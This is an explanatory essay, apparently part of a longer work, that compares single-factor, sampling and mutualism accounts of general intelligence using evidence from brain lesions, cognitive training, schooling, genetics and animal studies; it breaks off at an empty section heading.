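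*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online research note, tentatively suggests using the geometry of test scores, rather than their correlations, to distinguish a single general factor (g) from many sampled elements. If one factor determines people's expected scores on four tests, those scores must lie along a line in four-dimensional space, while a large number of sampled elements would scatter them in every direction. This works only if everything specific to a test is noise. If each test also drew on a stable ability of its own, people's expected scores would be scattered off the line even if g were real.

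### Mutualism: abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's elements never affect one another. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each helps others develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child work out better strategies, and better strategies use memory more efficiently. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water also had more kinds of plants and fish, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. A biologist would explain that factor by how water, plants and fish affect one another, without assuming a hidden quantity that good lakes have more of.

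They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other. The growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, and Kᵢ stands for the resources available to it, such as the size or speed of the relevant brain system. Mᵢⱼ is the coupling, or how much ability j helps ability i. Without any coupling, the ability grows quickly at first and then levels off at Kᵢ. Help from other abilities makes it level off higher. People differ in their resources and growth rates, but the couplings are the same for everyone.

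Growth stops when each ability equals its own resources plus the help it receives. For two abilities with coupling c in both directions, this means

x₁ = K₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + cx₁.

Solving the pair gives

x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂) / (1 − c²) and x₂ = (K₂ + cK₁) / (1 − c²).

Each ability now depends on both resources. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1, both numerators have a variance of 1 + c². Their covariance is 2c, because each resource enters one numerator in full and the other multiplied by c. The divisor 1 − c² is the same for everyone and cancels out, so

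r = 2c / (1 + c²).

A coupling of 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38. (The coupling has to be below 1, or the abilities would push each other up without limit.) Suppose one person has resources of 10 for both abilities, and another has 12 for the first ability and 10 for the second. The first person ends up at 12.5 on both abilities, and the second person at 14.6 and 12.9. The second person is better at both, though the two people differed in only one resource.

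Weak couplings add up when there are many abilities. With a coupling of 0.05, two abilities on their own would correlate at only 0.10. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent resources and every coupling set to 0.05. The abilities correlated at close to 0.5, near the 0.51 that the equilibrium equations predict, and a single factor fit the data well. When the researchers removed the couplings and instead made the resources correlate at 0.5, as a theory of g would suggest, the results looked much the same.

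The factor also persisted when the couplings changed. When the researchers varied them at random, making up to about a fifth negative so that some abilities held others back, the correlations remained mostly positive. Couplings of 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

In this model, g is roughly a weighted sum of a person's resources. Two people can have the same g because one has ample resources for memory and the other for language, so we shouldn't expect a single property of the brain to correspond to it. An ability can have a high g loading either because it helps many other abilities or because it is helped by them. The second reason might explain why vocabulary had higher loadings than Raven's matrices in the study by Johnson and colleagues, since learning words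 probably draws on many other abilities.

Van der Maas and colleagues say that several findings would count against their theory, including a variable that correlates perfectly with g, a strong general factor in infancy, and a clear link between scores in early infancy and adult intelligence. Gilles Gignac has reported that the general factor is fairly stable between ages two and a half and ten, which seems hard to reconcile with a theory in which correlations emerge during development. But in one of the 2006 simulations, the factor reached full strength before average ability had begun to rise, so stability from age two and a half does not rule the theory out.

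### Do vocabulary and reasoning help each other?

Mutualism also predicts that a person's level in one ability will affect later growth in another. In a simple theory of g, abilities don't directly affect each other, but all rise when g rises. In Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so the effect runs only from fluid ability to knowledge.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, compared these theories in 785 people aged 14 to 25. They tested everyone on vocabulary and matrix reasoning, and retested 566 about 18 months later. Allowing for each person's starting score on the same test, people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardised effect of 0.20), and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary (0.14). Each effect accounted for only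 2 to 4% of the differences in gains. By one standard statistical comparison, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three.

The researchers predicted that the effects would be stronger in younger children, who are developing faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested this with three rounds of data from 227 children aged 6 to 8. The effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning was 0.33 in one interval and 0.45 in the next, and the effect of reasoning on gains in vocabulary was 0.22 and 0.28. A later study, *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022), followed children with and without language disorder from age 7 to 13. Instead of matrix reasoning, it used a test in which children copy patterns with blocks, and it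 found effects of 0.13 to 0.28.

The pattern might be an artefact of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose two teenagers get the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because vocabulary and reasoning correlate, she is probably the better reasoner and scored below her usual level. Her score is likely to rise at the next test even if neither teenager has developed. In *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) simulated people whose true abilities never changed. When they fitted the kind of model Kievit and colleagues had used, the results often wrongly indicated that one ability promoted growth in the other.

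Sorjonen and colleagues then re-analysed the 2017 data. If a large vocabulary speeds up growth in reasoning, the effect should become negative when the analysis runs backwards in time. Instead, it remained slightly positive, though not statistically significant. When they stopped holding the initial reasoning score constant, the effect of vocabulary on the change in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02, which means that people with larger vocabularies did not gain more in reasoning overall.

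This doesn't refute mutualism. People with large vocabularies usually start with higher reasoning scores, which leaves them less room to improve, so an overall effect near zero could hide a real benefit. But the 2017 data can't separate such a benefit from regression to the mean, and they show little growth. Average reasoning scores rose only from 29.0 to 29.6, on a test where the highest scorers got 35.

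The study of younger children is harder to dismiss. It had three rounds of testing, and Kievit and colleagues allowed for measurement error using the test manual's figures, which don't capture a child's good and bad days. They also simulated 1,000 data sets in which g alone drove development, and their method correctly preferred the g model in 999. This shows that the method can recognise a simple g theory, but not that it would recognise a more complicated one. All these studies were observational. A child with a large vocabulary may end up in more demanding classes, which may improve her reasoning. An experiment that improved one ability and then measured the other would be much stronger evidence.

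### Process overlap theory

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes, but they describe those processes more specifically. Most tests require executive processes, which control attention and the contents of working memory. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* (2021) gives as examples updating what one holds in mind, inhibiting a response and shifting between tasks. Tests also require domain-specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) explains that, under this theory, g is a composite of several abilities and not an ability in its own right.

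The theory combines processes differently from Thomson's. Thomson added his elements together, so a strength in one could make up for a weakness in another. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) explains that in the newer theory, processes in the same domain can compensate for one another but executive processes cannot, so a weak executive process is a bottleneck.

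In a simplified version, the probability of solving a problem is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. Suppose a verbal problem takes an executive step and a verbal step, and a spatial problem takes the same executive step and a spatial one. One person completes the executive step half the time, and another does so 90% of the time. Both complete the verbal step 90% of the time and the spatial step 80% of the time. The first person solves 45% of the verbal problems and 40% of the spatial ones, and the second solves 81% and 72%. Even perfect verbal skill would raise the first person's verbal score only to 50%.

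Such a bottleneck could explain why tests correlate less strongly among more able people. A single cause with the same loadings for everyone would not produce this pattern. The theory also predicts that tests which rely heavily on executive processes will have the highest g loadings, and that g will be closely related to working memory.

An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) supports part of this. Burdening the part of working memory that controls attention made people worse at difficult matrix problems, but burdening the parts that store sounds or images did not. However, the article also reports that tasks that require keeping track of relations between items predict fluid intelligence much better than standard tests of executive control do. As the article notes, the theory lacks an exact list of executive functions, so a supporter can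 count whatever predicts intelligence as executive. And if one executive process accounted for all the overlap, the theory would be hard to distinguish from Spearman's.

### What a good one-factor fit can support

Sixteen tests that all correlate at 0.51 will fit a single factor perfectly, and their first principal component will account for 54% of the variance. At least three mechanisms can produce exactly these correlations, if the sampled elements are numerous enough:

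| Mechanism | What gives correlations of 0.51 | What one improvement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Every test has a g loading of 0.71 | Improving g raises all 16 scores equally |
| Sampling | Every test draws on 51% of the elements | Improving one element slightly raises about half of the scores |
| Mutualism | Every coupling is 0.05 | One more unit of resources for one ability eventually raises it by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19 |

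A good fit therefore justifies using one score to summarise how people in that population differ and to predict other things about them. It also rules out the possibility that the tests depend on entirely separate and unconnected abilities. It rules out some patterns of coupling too, such as abilities linked in a ring, which van der Maas and colleagues note produce correlations that no factor model can match. But a good fit is no reason to prefer a single cause to the other mechanisms in the table. The simulations don't disprove a single cause either, since they show only that the correlations could arise without one.

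The explanations may also each be partly right. Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that children differ in general ability from an early age and that mutualism then amplifies the differences. Sampling is also still possible, and Krakauer noted in 2026 that g can easily arise from overlapping samples.

In the sampling and mutualism models, the general factor comes from how human minds are built or how they grow. This matters for a universal measure of intelligence because a collection of agents whose abilities neither share parts nor help each other develop might have no general factor.

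## Brain injury, training, schooling and genes

A single general capacity, a pool of shared elements and a set of abilities that help each other grow can all produce the same correlations between tests, but they should respond differently when one part of the mind changes. Strokes and tumours cause such changes, and training and schooling are meant to. Genetic studies can instead show whether the same inherited differences contribute to different abilities.

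### Where damage lowers general performance

In scans of healthy people, the same parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, called the multiple-demand system, become active during many different difficult tasks. Activity doesn't prove that a region is necessary, so Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, studied 80 people with damage to limited areas of the cortex. Damage to each of the system's regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not. The researchers thought that earlier studies had found no clear pattern because they compared whole lobes, which grouped patients with damage to the system together with patients whose damage was outside it.

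The patients had taken no intelligence tests before their injuries, so the researchers estimated their earlier scores from their age and performance on a word-reading test, since brain damage tends to affect word reading less than reasoning. In 33 healthy people, such estimates correlated at about 0.7 with actual reasoning scores. This left about half of the variation in those scores unexplained, so any one patient's estimated loss is rough.

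In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), Gläscher and colleagues calculated the general factor, g, from a range of tests in 241 patients and mapped where brain damage was associated with a low score. They found a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the white matter that connects distant regions. They suggest that g draws on connections between regions that integrate verbal, spatial, working-memory and executive processes. This result fits a sampling theory as well as it fits a single capacity, because damage to white matter that many processes share would lower many scores at once.

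*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of reasoning, reported a different location. The researchers gave 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. The healthy group solved 8.7 on average, and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did about as well, at 8.1. Patients with left frontal damage averaged 7.7, and those with right frontal damage averaged 6.5. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand system predicted the scores.

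The conflict is smaller than it looks. The comparison group was small, since only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to the multiple-demand system. Cipolotti and colleagues also defined the extent of damage as the share of a patient's lesion that fell inside the system, so a tiny lesion entirely inside it counted as 100%. Measuring the volume of damage could give a different answer.

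The latest study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), analysed results from 473 patients on 23 tests. It linked low g mostly to damage in the left hemisphere, especially where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Matrix problems have a spatial element and many other tests require language, which might explain why one study implicates the right hemisphere and the other the left. But Sozer and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of verbal and visual tests, and could not explain why low g was linked more to damage on the left.

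They also describe two patients with low visuospatial scores. One had damage in the right hemisphere and average g, so the weakness was specific. The other had damage in the left hemisphere and low g, which accounted for the poor spatial scores. The statistical model treated g and the specific abilities as uncorrelated from the start, so the distinction between the two patients depends partly on that assumption.

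Even if researchers agreed on a location, that would not show that it explains g in healthy people. A blown fuse darkens a whole house, but better fuses don't explain why some houses are brighter than others. Similarly, people may all need a certain brain region to reason, but differ in how well they reason because of something else.

### When one ability fails alone

Other patients lose one ability and keep the rest. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could not tell from a sentence's grammar who had done what to whom. But they could solve subtractions, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets, so they still understood structure in arithmetic.

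Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small stretch of chromosome 7, causes a general intellectual weakness and a severe spatial one from birth. People who have it usually score well below average on IQ tests. They often talk fluently and recognise faces well, but have great difficulty copying a pattern with blocks. Comparisons with typical children of the same age found that their language is also usually below average, though by much less than their spatial ability. Earlier accounts had described their language as intact.

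Savants have the opposite profile, with one outstanding skill and low ability in most other areas. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied a man, Christopher, who could translate from more than a dozen languages but scored far below average on non-verbal tests and could not live independently. His case shows that high general ability isn't necessary for learning languages. We can't infer much from it about how general ability and language learning are related in most people, since savants are rare and often practise their skill obsessively.

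A single lost ability is weak evidence for separate abilities. If a patient can count but can no longer do algebra, he may have lost part of one general capacity but kept enough for the easier task. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails at task A but not task B, and another fails at B but not A. Different degrees of damage to one capacity can't easily produce both patterns, so the tasks must depend on at least partly different things.

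Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), looked for a double dissociation in the same 80 patients as before. They scanned 63 healthy people who were remembering locations in a grid and 220 who were reading sentences or lists of invented words. From these scans they calculated the probability that each point in the brain belonged to the multiple-demand system or to the language system. They used these probabilities to calculate how much damage each patient had to each system. They also tested the patients' verbal fluency by asking them to produce as many words as possible beginning with a given letter.

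| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency, after removing the part related to reasoning scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Language system | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.28 |

People with more damage to the multiple-demand system tended to reason worse, and those with more damage to the language system tended to be less fluent. Both links are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about the most severe language damage.

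Across these patients, verbal fluency and reasoning scores correlated at 0.41. Woolgar and colleagues removed that overlap from the fluency scores before relating them to the damage, so their double dissociation concerns the part of fluency that reasoning does not predict. A double dissociation therefore cannot by itself refute a general factor, only the idea that g is the only ability the tests measure. In Spearman's theory, one injury could destroy what is specific to a verbal test and another what is specific to a spatial test, while g still made the two scores correlate across the population.

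### Whether training one ability improves others

If the mind had one general capacity that grew stronger with exercise, practice at a demanding task should improve performance on quite different ones. Psychologists call this far transfer, and improvement on similar tasks near transfer. Training working memory seemed a promising way to produce far transfer because working memory correlates strongly with fluid intelligence. In the n-back task, a common training exercise, people watch a stream of items and respond when one matches the item that appeared, say, three steps earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that a few weeks of this practice improved fluid intelligence.

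Later evidence is much less encouraging. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons between trained people and control groups, from 87 publications. According to a summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training improved performance on the trained tasks, or very similar ones, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and on other working-memory tasks by about 0.3. On tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, reading and arithmetic, the average gain was below 0.1, or less than 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

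*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the small gain in adults' non-verbal ability was 0.20 standard deviations in comparisons with people who did nothing, but only 0.10 in comparisons with people who did some other activity. This suggests that part of the gain came from motivation or expectation. The five largest effects came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell for no clear reason, and by more than the trained group's scores rose.

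Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), asked whether some kinds of training or some age groups were exceptions. They combined meta-analyses of working-memory training with others on music, chess, video games and games that involve physical exercise. After they adjusted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, average far transfer was zero, and the programmes did not differ beyond chance. Training did produce near transfer. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that near transfer in children was larger the more closely a test resembled the training.

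Sala and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that this lack of generalisation is "an invariant of human cognition", because most of the programmes were short. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* points out that 10 or 12 hours on one task would hardly be expected to change such a broad and stable property. A general capacity could also be real and not respond to practice, just as adult height helps in many sports but doesn't increase with training. The failure of far transfer therefore counts against the idea that g can be strengthened by exercise, but not against the existence of a fixed g.

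It does not rule out weak mutualism either. In the simulation with 16 abilities, extra resources for one ability raised each of the others by about a sixth as much as they raised that one. If training really improved working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, each of the other abilities would eventually gain only 0.05, or less than one IQ point. Sala and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 just as reliably would take more than 6,000 per group, and the typical group in these studies had about 20.

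### What a year of schooling improves

School lasts far longer than any training programme and covers many more skills. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. They separated three research designs, which gave different gains for each extra year of education:

| Comparison | Gain per year (IQ points) |
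|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| People who did and did not have to stay at school longer because of a change in the law | 2.06 |
| People with the same earlier test scores but different amounts of later education | 1.20 |

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with different areas making the change at different times. Ritchie, Bates and Deary explain in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) that the timing was essentially random, so the reform let researchers compare young men who had to stay at school with similar men who could leave. Test scores from more than 100,000 men at the start of military service gave an estimated gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling.

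Comparing people with the same earlier scores gives weaker evidence, because those scores contain measurement error. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that this inflates the apparent benefit of higher education. Suppose that future university students average 110 on a test at 18 and other people average 95, and that 80% of the variation within each group is genuine. If a future student and a non-student both score 110, regression to the mean makes the non-student's expected score on the next test 95 + 0.8 × 15 = 107, while the student's is still 110. After three more years of education, the student will seem to have gained a point a year from it, even if it had no effect on his intelligence.

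*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a substitute for randomly assigning people to stay at school. It estimated that each extra year of schooling raised intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and also found an effect of intelligence on years of schooling. The method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through schooling, or that the analysis can correct for any other route. That is hard to verify because the two traits share so many genes. But the evidence that basic schooling raises test scores does not depend on this study, since the start-date and law-change comparisons are fairly strong.

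A higher IQ score does not have to mean higher g. Suppose a battery has ten tests, every pair correlates at 0.45, and a year of school improves only vocabulary and arithmetic, by half a standard deviation each. Measured in standard deviations of a single test, the total rises by 1. The total's own standard deviation is √(10 + 90 × 0.45), or about 7.1, so the gain is 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points. Lessons in two skills could therefore raise IQ scores as much as they rise after compulsory schooling is extended.

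Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested this possibility in 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at age 70. If education had raised g, people with more schooling should have done better on all ten tests, roughly in proportion to how strongly each depends on g. The researchers compared three models, in which education improved g, particular skills directly, or both. The model in which education improved only particular skills fitted best.

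The result comes from an observational study of one generation of older Scots. The tests at 70 also came half a century after most of them had left education, so a gain in general ability in youth could have faded. Still, the result is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is consistent with what schools teach. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schooling mainly trains knowledge, though it might also help fluid abilities by teaching better strategies or regularly exercising memory and reasoning.

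The findings on schooling make it harder to treat IQ as a direct measure of one underlying quantity. If two groups have had different amounts of education, a difference in their scores may partly reflect particular skills rather than that quantity, which would be a failure of measurement invariance.

### Genes that affect many abilities

Twin studies had long suggested that largely the same genes influence verbal ability, non-verbal ability, reading and mathematics. *DNA Evidence for Strong Genome-Wide Pleiotropy of Cognitive and Learning Abilities* (Trzaskowski, Davis and colleagues, 2013) was among the first studies to test this with DNA from unrelated people, using 1.7 million genetic markers in a sample of about 2,500. Pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits.

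Later studies have used far larger samples to calculate genetic correlations. A genetic correlation is 1 if the variants that raise scores on one test raise scores on another in exact proportion, and 0 if their effects on the two tests are unrelated. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* reports the genetic correlations between 12 measures from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. All 66 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.89 and averaging 0.49. The positive manifold therefore appears in genetic influences as well as in test scores. The measures fell into three clusters, one of which contained only the two measures of reaction time.

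In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (2021), Javier de la Fuente and colleagues fitted a general factor to the genetic correlations among seven UK Biobank tests, each taken by between about 11,000 and 332,000 people. This genetic g accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in a test, with a range of 9% to 95%. These are shares of the genetic variation only. In the study of 12 measures, common DNA variants accounted for 3 to 22% of all the variation in scores.

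Many genes contribute to genetic g. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* linked general cognitive function to 148 regions of the genome and, in a separate analysis, to 709 genes. Scores built from people's DNA predicted at most 4.3% of the variation in new samples. Genetic g also seems to act unevenly on the brain. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* found that the genetic overlap between g and brain structure varied significantly across the cortex.

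Different tests would share genetic influences if g were a single biological property, such as the efficiency of nerve cells, but also if Thomson's sampling theory were correct. Even if each genetic variant affected only one of his elements, two tests that drew on many of the same elements would share many genetic influences.

Mutualism can produce genetic correlations between abilities even if every variant acts directly on only one ability. A variant that improves memory also helps reasoning and vocabulary to develop, so it will be associated with higher scores on all three. In the simulation with 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05, the genetic correlations would be 0.51 if the genetic influences on each ability's resources were independent and equally strong. That is close to the real average of 0.49, but van der Maas and colleagues chose the couplings to give realistic correlations between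 scores, so the match is not independent support for their theory. Schooling could have a similar effect if a variant that makes reading easier keeps a child in education for longer and the extra schooling improves her other abilities.

In principle, the pattern of each variant's effects could distinguish these explanations. If a variant acted only through a single g, its effect on each test should be proportional to that test's genetic loading. In the 16-ability version of mutualism, a variant's effect on the ability it acts on directly should be about six times its effect on any other. De la Fuente and colleagues found both variants with broad effects and variants linked to particular tests. But a broad effect could also come from a variant that influences many elements at once, and the individual effects are so small that even huge samples measure them imprecisely.

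Some of the genetic overlap may come from mate choice rather than shared biology. If people who are good with words tend to have children with people who are good with numbers, their children inherit variants for both, and the two sets of variants become correlated in the population. Richard Border and colleagues showed in 2022 that this kind of mate choice can substantially inflate genetic correlations between traits.

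## Animal studies: general ability or separate adaptations

If laboratory mice that learn one task quickly also tend to learn others quickly, language and schooling can't be the whole explanation for a general factor, because mice have neither. Comparisons between species bear more directly on a universal measure, because they test whether different kinds of mind can be ranked in a single order.

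### Two views of how minds evolve

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that natural selection builds separate mental mechanisms, often called modules, for separate problems. The reasoning, set out in *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), is that when a species faces the same problem for many generations, selection favours an inborn solution that works quickly and needs little learning. The resulting behaviour can look more intelligent than it is. For example, a digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside, but if interrupted, it has to start the whole sequence again.

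On the other view, natural selection also produces a general ability to learn and solve new problems. This ability is useful when conditions change unpredictably, but it seems to need a lot of brain tissue, which uses much energy. An animal may also not learn what it needs in time, and if it relied on general learning alone, it would have too many things to notice and too many possible responses to try. Burkart and colleagues think that many species combine general ability with separate adaptations, and that inborn preferences and the example of older animals guide what the young learn.

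If mice have a general capacity as well as separate modules, those that are good at finding their way should also tend to be good at telling smells apart, whereas the two abilities need not go together if minds consist only of modules. But comparing mice in this way can't detect a module that works equally well in all of them. Sauce and Matzel (2013), in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, use scurvy as an example. All humans lack a working gene for making vitamin C, so differences in diet explain who gets the disease. Likewise, a general factor among mice would be compatible with many modules that all mice share.

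### Mice

*Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice* (Matzel, Han and colleagues, 2003) tested 56 mice on five tasks: learning to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, get through a maze, pick out a smell, and find their way in a pool of water. All five tasks loaded in the same direction on one factor, which accounted for 38% of the variation.

That is close to the figure for human test batteries, but the correlations behind it are weaker. By the formula for equally correlated tests, a first component of 38% across five tasks corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.2, while 40% across ten human tests corresponds to 0.33. If the five tasks were unrelated, the first component would account for 20% of the variance in a very large sample and about 28% in a sample of 56, because small samples contain chance correlations. A later analysis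 of 241 mice on the same kind of battery also gave 38%, when unrelated tasks would have given about 24%, so chance is not the whole explanation. That analysis also found a separate factor for spatial tasks.

Differences in boldness could produce a general factor without any difference in intelligence, because a nervous mouse might do badly at everything. In a further study of 43 mice, Matzel and his collaborators took 21 measures of exploration, fear, fitness and sensory or motor ability. The general factor was not related to direct measures of fear or to running and swimming ability, but mice with high scores explored more. Two experiments suggest that exploring more did not in itself make them better learners. Drugs that reduce anxiety and early experience of new environments each made mice explore more without improving their scores. Mice with high scores may explore more because they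 get used to unfamiliar places faster.

The mouse factor is also related to some of the same abilities as the human one. It correlates most strongly with selective attention, and it predicts how well mice infer the meaning of a new item by elimination. In one experiment with 29 mice, training working memory raised scores on the general factor, mainly by improving attention. The sample was small and human training studies have mostly failed to produce such broad gains, so the result needs repeating before researchers rely on it.

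### Chimpanzees and children

Esther Herrmann and colleagues developed the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks on the physical and social world, such as remembering where food is, comparing quantities and following someone's gaze. In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), they analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 of the tasks and found no general factor in either group. The chimpanzees' scores yielded two factors, one spatial and one that mixed physical and social tasks. The children's scores yielded separate spatial, physical and social factors.

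William Hopkins, Jamie Russell and Jennifer Schaeffer reached the opposite conclusion in *Chimpanzee Intelligence Is Heritable* (2014). They gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the tasks and found a general factor. Relatives tended to have similar overall scores, and the researchers attributed about 53% of the variation in these scores to genes. They retested 86 of the animals two years later and got similar results.

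Much of this disagreement comes from the statistics. Herrmann and colleagues assigned tasks to domains in advance and tested how well those domains fitted the scores, while Hopkins and colleagues derived the factors from the scores. Even in the Hopkins data, the general factor seemed to disappear when the researchers rotated the factors, as Thurstone had done with human scores. The result for children also suggests that the 2010 analysis was poorly suited to finding a general factor, since human scores normally yield one. Burkart and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive, partly because scores on some tasks hardly varied.

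But a single score describes a chimpanzee's performance on some of these tasks much better than on others. A reanalysis of the Hopkins data found loadings on the chimpanzee factor from 0.05 to 0.61, so the factor accounts for 37% of the variation in one task and almost none in another.

### How strongly do animals' abilities correlate?

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which the researchers consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

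When two tasks correlate at 0.185, one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other, and two randomly chosen animals rank in the same order on both about 56% of the time. Yet six tasks with this average correlation would still give a first component that explains about 32% of the variation, which looks fairly close to the human figure. Low correlations also make a total score less reliable. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.185, animals' totals on six tasks would correlate at only 0.58 with their totals on six others. With correlations of 0.4, as in many human batteries, the totals would correlate at 0.80.

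Studies of birds show how little the size of the first component can mean in a small sample. Each of these used six tasks:

| Birds | Number tested | First component | Expected from six unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 27.5% | about 30% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% | about 32% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 44% | about 36% |

Only the last figure is clearly above what chance would typically produce, and it comes from 11 birds. Larger studies are more useful. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since reported a general structure in another bird species, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

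Weak correlations are not good evidence for modules either. If animals had separate abilities, tasks that draw on the same ability should correlate strongly, but they often don't. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear sign that several tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response, measured one ability. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, even very similar learning tasks mostly correlated weakly in pheasants.

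Measurement error probably explains part of this. An animal may be hungry one day and distracted the next, and researchers can rarely give it as many problems as a human test contains. If half the variation in each task's scores were noise, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. The evidence therefore favours some general factor in mice and perhaps in other species, but it does not show that this factor is as dominant as the one in humans.

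### Comparing species

Species can be compared as individuals are, by testing whether those that do well on one kind of task also do well on others. Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson did this for 24 groups of primates in a 2006 meta-analysis. They combined results from nine kinds of laboratory problem, such as reaching around a barrier, tracking a hidden object and learning that a previously correct choice had become wrong. One factor accounted for most of the differences. Great apes outperformed all other primates, and groups with larger brains tended to score higher.

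In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the five measures. The resulting ranking of species agreed with the one from Deaner's laboratory data, which is good evidence that the ranking is not just a product of one method.

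However, *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that 96% of the recorded cases of tool use come from three genera: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. The pattern remains after correcting for how much researchers have studied each species, but tool use can do little to rank the other genera. Burkart and colleagues note that comparing a wide range of species also makes a single factor look stronger, because the gap between apes and lemurs outweighs differences between close relatives.

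Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) point out in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* that a factor across species need not have the same cause as a factor within one. Suppose that one species averages 3 out of 10 on each of two tasks and another averages 7, and that within each species the scores on the two tasks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. In a pooled sample with equal numbers of each species, the two tasks correlate at 0.8, even though an animal's score on one task does not predict how it compares with its own species on the other.

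Researchers who tested individuals from several species found less support for a general factor. In *A Modular Mind*, Amici and colleagues (2012) analysed how 99 animals from seven primate species performed on 17 tasks, and found that performance depended mainly on the species and the type of task. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores were too noisy, and some of the species too similar in general ability, to reveal a general factor. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to say what result would count against one.

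### What a factor across species would mean

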